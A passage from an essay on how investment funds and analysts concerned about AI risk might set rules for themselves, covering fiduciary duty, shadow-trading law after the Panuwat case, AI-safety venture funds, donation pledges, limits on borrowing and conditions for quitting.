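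Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, people who manage other people's money in the United States are fiduciaries. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides their duty into care and loyalty. Care includes making a reasonable effort to understand the client's objectives and giving advice that fits them. Loyalty means that the adviser must not put her own interests ahead of the client's. She must remove any conflict of interest that might sway her advice, even unconsciously, or disclose it fully so that the client can decide whether to accept the conflict.

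A wish to slow AI down is probably such a conflict. Suppose a manager expects a memory-chip company's shares to rise by 40%, but leaves them out of the fund because the company's next factory would speed up AI. If she is right about the shares, her investors miss a gain of $4 million on a $10 million position. If she tells them she thought the shares were too expensive, she has deceived them. Even if she says nothing, she may have broken the law, because the SEC can win some cases by showing negligence, without proving intent to mislead.

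She can follow the same policy openly if her investors agree to it. The SEC lets an adviser and a client shape the duty by contract, provided the client understands the terms. But even an experienced client cannot waive the duty altogether, and a blanket waiver of all conflicts is inconsistent with the Act. A clause that let the manager put AI safety ahead of returns whenever she liked might fail for that reason. A list of specific exclusions is safer, since investors can see what they are giving up.

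A fund's mandate, which sets out how it may invest, could ban buying newly issued shares in companies that train the most powerful AI models. Investors can give up large gains under such a ban. Situational Awareness's Anthropic shares rose to 14.8 times what the fund paid for them. A $100 million fund that turned down a $5 million investment with the same return would have missed $69 million of gains. Few investments do so well, but investors should see a figure like this before they consent to the ban.

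Some clients may be unable to consent to lower returns for the sake of AI safety. The trustees of American company pension funds would struggle to justify this, because a law called ERISA requires them to act only for the benefit of the funds' members. A foundation that pays for safety work could justify it much more easily.

The SEC's interpretation doesn't cover impersonal advice, such as a newsletter that is the same for every subscriber. A worried analyst who writes one has more freedom to leave a company out, though she still can't lie about it.

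### Unreleased models and the Panuwat case

People who work on AI safety often know things that investors would pay to hear. Some of them test models before release, and others have friends or spouses at AI developers. The case of Matthew Panuwat suggests that they could break insider-trading law by trading on this information, even if they never trade the shares of the company it came from.

Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, which made a cancer drug. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and within minutes he bought options on the shares of Incyte, another cancer-drug company. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when the deal became public. The SEC sued him, and in 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading.

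Lawyers call this shadow trading. Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024) defines it as trading shares of a company that wasn't the direct subject of the confidential information, but whose price the information affected. Baker and Erroll's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (2024) reports that Panuwat had to pay $321,197.40, three times his profit, and can never again be an officer or director of a public company. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that he faced no criminal charges.

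According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, the trial court reasoned that Medivation and Incyte belonged to the same small part of the drug industry, so important news about one was important to the other. It also reasoned that Panuwat breached his duty to his employer by using its information in a way that its trading policy and confidentiality agreement prohibited.

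Panuwat appealed, and three judges heard the arguments in June 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes a dispute over the word "including" in Medivation's policy. The policy barred employees from using the company's secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", including its collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. The trial court read the list as examples, but Panuwat says it was complete and that Incyte didn't fit any of its categories.

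One of the judges called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch". He also asked whether an employer's written policy should override the general idea that an employee owes a duty simply because the company trusted him with its secrets. Akin Gump thinks Panuwat might get a new trial, but probably not an outright win. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. If it sides with the SEC, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory.

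AI companies are at least as closely connected as drug companies. When DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Suppose someone tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, learns that it needs a tenth of the usual number of chips, and bets against Nvidia before the release. She would be in much the same position as Panuwat, and perhaps a worse one, because Nvidia supplies AI developers and a policy like Medivation's would therefore cover it even on his narrow reading.

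Analysts can also break insider trading rules by acting on what friends or relatives tell them. Under an SEC rule, a duty of confidence can arise when someone agrees to keep a secret, or when two people are in the habit of sharing secrets. The rule usually presumes such a duty between spouses, siblings, and parents and children. A hedge fund analyst who shares a house with an employee of an AI developer should therefore assume that she can't trade on what her housemate tells her about the company. Aschenbrenner's fund faces a similar problem and requires advance approval for trades in his wife's employer.

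A safety-aligned fund could go further by listing the companies about which any employee has heard something confidential, and banning trades in those companies and their main suppliers until the news is public. The ban would be expensive for a fund whose investors are partly paying for its connections. It would also depend on employees reporting what they hear, which is easier if the fund doesn't punish them for the lost trades.

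### Funds that already have a safety aim

A few venture funds say they exist to make AI safer. They mostly make primary investments, so it matters a great deal whether the companies they choose reduce AI risk.

Juniper Ventures started its first fund in 2024 and invests only in AI assurance, meaning products that check, secure or control AI systems. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. That fund's first three investments were Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for people with sensitive data.

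Juniper takes a broad view of assurance: its description on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, includes energy, hardware and computing power (MATS's *Juniper Ventures*). Safer chips would fit a safety aim, but cheaper electricity for data centres would help any developer train a bigger model. An investor who wants slower capability growth would need to ask which of these Juniper intends to fund.

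The best-known company Juniper has backed is Goodfire, which studies how neural networks work internally. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced that Juniper and others had invested $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. This suggests that safety research can attract ordinary investors, but Juniper won't receive cash from its investment until it sells its shares. Methods for understanding and editing a model could also make the model more capable.

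Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund. It planned to invest $100,000 in each start-up at a valuation of no more than $10 million, for a stake of at least about 1%. TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund* reported that he wanted companies whose main purpose was safe AI, but defined this very broadly. His definition could include tools for business negotiation but not fully autonomous weapons. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston treated whether to accelerate as settled and asked whether it could be done safely. An investor who wants AI to slow down would therefore be funding an aim she doesn't share.

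Halcyon combines a venture fund with a nonprofit that makes grants and helps people start safety organisations. Its founder, Mike McCormick, started the nonprofit first and discussed why on The Delphi Podcast. In *Halcyon Futures*, a profile in the business directory Founder Lodge, he claims that in two years Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies, which raised over $300 million from others. That figure measures fundraising, and some of the money would have gone to safety work anyway.

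Halcyon and the Safe AI Fund have also supported research that is unlikely to earn them anything. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names both among the backers of a £27 million grant programme for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

The closest thing to a shared code is Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, which 21 investors have endorsed. They promise, among other things, to make sure the companies they fund test AI models thoroughly, look for "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" and protect against misuse.

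The pledge is a weak safeguard against catastrophe. Most of it concerns cyber security and American national interests. It covers only new investments in which the signatory leads the round, and signatories promise only their "best efforts". They also say they have an obligation to seek the highest possible return. The pledge would not stop them from funding a company that follows good security practice while building more powerful AI as fast as it can.

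### What to buy and whom to work for

A fund could refuse to buy newly issued shares or debt from frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. In an online discussion about whether governments should own part of the AI industry, one participant suggested a similar rule for governments. They would buy only existing shares of listed companies and stay out of those companies' stock-market listings and later share sales, to avoid giving the companies more money for AI.

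The ban is easy to check, but a fund can evade it by financing a company that builds data centres for a developer. It should therefore also cover any company that will spend most of the new money on computing power for frontier models. Buying shares from a developer's employees gives the developer no cash, but it makes the employees' pay more attractive, so a strict fund would avoid that too.

If only one fund refuses to invest, another buyer may take its place. In the earlier example of ten investors, the company lost no money until more than five had refused. Another participant in the discussion proposed that the owners of AI companies sign contracts to give up some of their power, to take effect only if other owners did the same. Investors could adapt this by promising to stay out of a funding round once, say, eight of the ten had signed. They would need legal advice first, since Texas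 and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production.

Managers and analysts could also choose their investors and clients by what they do with their profits. Nobody seems to have published this as a rule for AI funds, but it follows from the comparison of the analyst's three clients, and Messinger's worry about Situational Awareness's backers also supports it. Paladin Capital Group's pledge includes a limited version, which commits investors to find out who their co-investors are and avoid those controlled by countries that the US government considers dangerous.

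A fund could ask anyone who supplies more than 5% of its money what they have spent on AI companies and political campaigns in the last few years, and keep the right to return their money later. It would raise less as a result, partly because wealthy people dislike such questions. An accelerationist could still avoid detection by investing through another fund or giving to political groups that don't name their donors. But the rule will identify investors who support acceleration openly, and those cases matter most because a fund that knowingly enriches such an investor is hardest to excuse.

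### Freedom to criticise

One of Tallinn's critics proposed that investors publish their concerns about an AI company before they invest, so that their money looks less like an endorsement. But Tallinn said that worries about a start-up doing more harm than good are extremely rare outside AI, and that venture capitalists who admit to such worries find it harder to raise money. An investor who publishes her concerns first may therefore lose the deal and some of her own backers.

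An investor may also be unable to publish her best reasons. Wei Dai's doubts about Anthropic came partly from a private document, and start-ups usually show their plans only to people who promise secrecy. She can also easily evade the rule by publishing something bland, such as a hope that the company will act responsibly. She should name a few things the company might do wrong, with dates, so that others can later check whether it did them and whether she objected.

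Investors also need to protect their right to criticize a company after they invest. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish people for it. Investors could ask for the same promise before they invest. SEC rules protect people who report possible securities violations to the regulator, but not people who tell a newspaper that a company is careless about extinction risk.

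A fund manager who publicly criticizes AI companies can hurt her clients. If she supports a law that would cut the value of the fund's shares by a tenth, her investors may complain that she worked against them. The mandate should say that she and her staff can support AI regulation in their own names, even if it costs the fund money. She should also disclose what the fund owns whenever she speaks, though the experiment with jars of coins showed that disclosure does little to help listeners correct for bias. No contract can make her speak, and she can still keep quiet if she hopes to invest in a company's next funding round.

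### Giving, selling and borrowing

The charity Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to sign a legally binding promise to donate part of what they make when they sell their companies. A fund manager could make a similar promise to donate part of her fees. Unlike the Anthropic founders, she could not revoke her promise, and it would keep her from putting off donating until after one more good year.

A manager can keep a pledge to donate and still give very little. If she promises half of her firm's profits, she can raise her own salary until no profits remain. Money she promises to put into a donor-advised fund can stay there for decades. A better pledge would cover a fixed percentage of all the fees she receives and set a date by which working charities must get the money. The drawback is that she can't change her mind if her family needs the money or if she stops believing that donations help.

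Fixed dates are also useful for selling. American executives often trade under written plans that they adopt when they have no inside information, which gives them a defence against accusations of insider trading if important news comes out later. No one has argued in print for using such plans to keep investors worried about AI risk honest, but they would have two benefits. An investor couldn't put off a sale because her charity might get more next year, and she would have a defence if someone accused her of selling on a friend's tip.

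Suppose she has $8 million of AI shares and sells an eighth of the original holding each quarter. If the price stays flat for a year and then falls by two thirds, she has $4 million in cash and $1.3 million in shares, for a total of about $5.3 million, twice what she would have if she had sold nothing. If the price triples instead, she has $16 million instead of $24 million. A mission hedger might reasonably want to keep more shares in case the price rises, so the plan has to fit her reason for owning them. To make the plan hard to evade, she would have to promise not to cancel it when prices rise.

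A limit on borrowing would help prevent forced sales like the one that broke Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner stopped borrowing after July 2026, but nobody seems to have proposed making a permanent limit a rule for safety-aligned funds. A collapse does more harm at such a fund than at an ordinary one, since it can also wipe out planned donations and embarrass people who warn about AI.

US mutual funds can borrow up to a third of their total assets, which lets them hold $1.50 of investments for each dollar of investors' money. That would be too much for a fund that owns little except AI shares. If those shares fell by 60%, investors would keep only 10 cents of each dollar. If the fund held $1.10 of investments per dollar instead, they would keep 34 cents. The fund would then own only about $1.30 of shares for each remaining dollar of investors' money, so its lenders would have little reason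 to panic.

A rule that bans only loans is easy to evade, because options and other contracts can produce the same gains and losses without borrowing. The rule should therefore limit how much the fund could lose. For example, the fund might have to show each month that it could meet all its debts after a 60% fall in its AI shares, without counting any gains from short sales. This would reduce profits in good years, and therefore donations.

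### Deciding beforehand when to leave

People who take jobs they have doubts about often expect to quit if things get bad, but things usually get worse gradually. Before starting, a manager or analyst could write down what would make her leave. Her list might include the client funding a campaign against AI safety laws, the fund buying new shares in a frontier developer without telling its investors, or her own donations falling below a certain level. Such a list resembles AI developers' safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but no one seems to have recommended one for AI investors in particular.

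Those policies also show how the rule can fail. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and a private list is far easier to rewrite. She could give a copy to two friends who don't work in finance and ask them to check it with her every year. She gives up nothing until she has to follow the rule, but following it could end her career, and her replacement may care less about safety than she does.

### The rules applied to a fund and an analyst

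Situational Awareness never promised to follow rules like these, but its record gives some idea of what the rules would have changed. The table compares the fund with an analyst who researches AI shares for a pension fund.

| Rule | Situational Awareness LP | Pension fund analyst |
|---|---|---|
| No new shares in frontier developers | No investment in Anthropic | She asks to leave such deals to a colleague |
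| Choose principals by their use of profits | The fund questions each large backer | She checks once, before taking the job |
| Publish concerns before investing | A public note on each AI developer it funds | She can raise concerns only inside the firm |
| Keep the right to criticise | A clause in the agreement with investors | A clause in her employment contract |
| Binding donation pledge | A fixed percentage of all fees | A fixed percentage of her pay |
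| Sales on fixed dates | Aschenbrenner withdraws part of his own stake each year | She sells any AI shares of her own |
| Limit on leverage | Little or no borrowing | Applies only to her own savings |
| Conditions for quitting | It returns outside investors' money | She resigns |

The rules affect one another. If the fund had turned down Anthropic but borrowed just as heavily, its investors would have had far less left after July. If it had also avoided borrowing, it could have kept its listed shares and gained when they recovered. A safety-aligned fund that gives up the best private investments therefore has even more reason not to borrow.

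A pledge to donate fees could have moved money to charity before the crash. If the fund made $1 billion in 2025 and charged the usual 20% of profits, a pledge to donate half of that fee within three months would have given charities $100 million by the spring of 2026.

Nearly all of the rules are easy for the analyst to follow, because the pension fund has no plans for AI and she has little power over what it buys. To follow the first rule, she has to say openly when she doesn't want to work on a deal. Writing a gloomy report on it because she dislikes it would break her duty to her employer.

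She might lose $300,000 by resigning, because finance firms often hold back part of a bonus for several years. A pledge of a fixed sum, such as $200,000 a year, would make quitting even harder to afford, because she would still owe it after losing her salary, so the table uses a percentage of pay. She could also save a year's living costs in cash before making large donations.

### Strict rules and the people who ignore them

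One objection is that strict rules would leave the money and influence to people who care less about safety. Tallinn partly defends his Anthropic investment this way, saying he thinks venture capitalists would have taken his place. If every worried investor stays out of funding rounds, turns away rich clients and refuses to borrow, most of those who meet AI executives and sit on their boards will be people who dismiss the danger.

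The objection that these rules reduce a manager's influence is stronger against some rules than others. A manager who turns down a funding round or a large client gives up money and a chance to be heard. But she gives up very little influence by donating part of her fees on a fixed date, and a fund that doesn't borrow may end up with more influence than one that does, because lenders can't force it to sell in a panic.

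One argument for strict rules is that loose ones would make the safety label worthless. The label is valuable because it persuades other people to help the fund. Donors may invest in it because they think its profits will do good, and researchers may explain their work to it or join it for lower pay. If any fund can call itself safety-aligned after publishing one essay about AI risk, the least scrupulous managers gain most from the name. American mutual funds whose names suggest a particular industry generally have to keep at least 80% of their assets in it, but that rule doesn't cover hedge funds or venture funds.

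A larger fund with looser rules may not give more away. Suppose a strict fund raises $200 million and a loose one raises $1 billion, both earn 20% in a year, and both managers charge a fifth of the profit. The strict manager receives $8 million and has bound herself to donate half, or $4 million. The loose manager receives $40 million and intends to be generous. If he gives away a tenth, he also donates $4 million, but he has put five times as much money into AI companies.

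If he actually gives half, he donates $20 million, and the objection looks much stronger. Outsiders could then check his gifts against his promise. A manager who finds one of the rules too costly can drop it and say so. Investors who know that a fund buys new shares in AI developers, borrows nothing and must give away half its fees can decide whether to call it safety-aligned.
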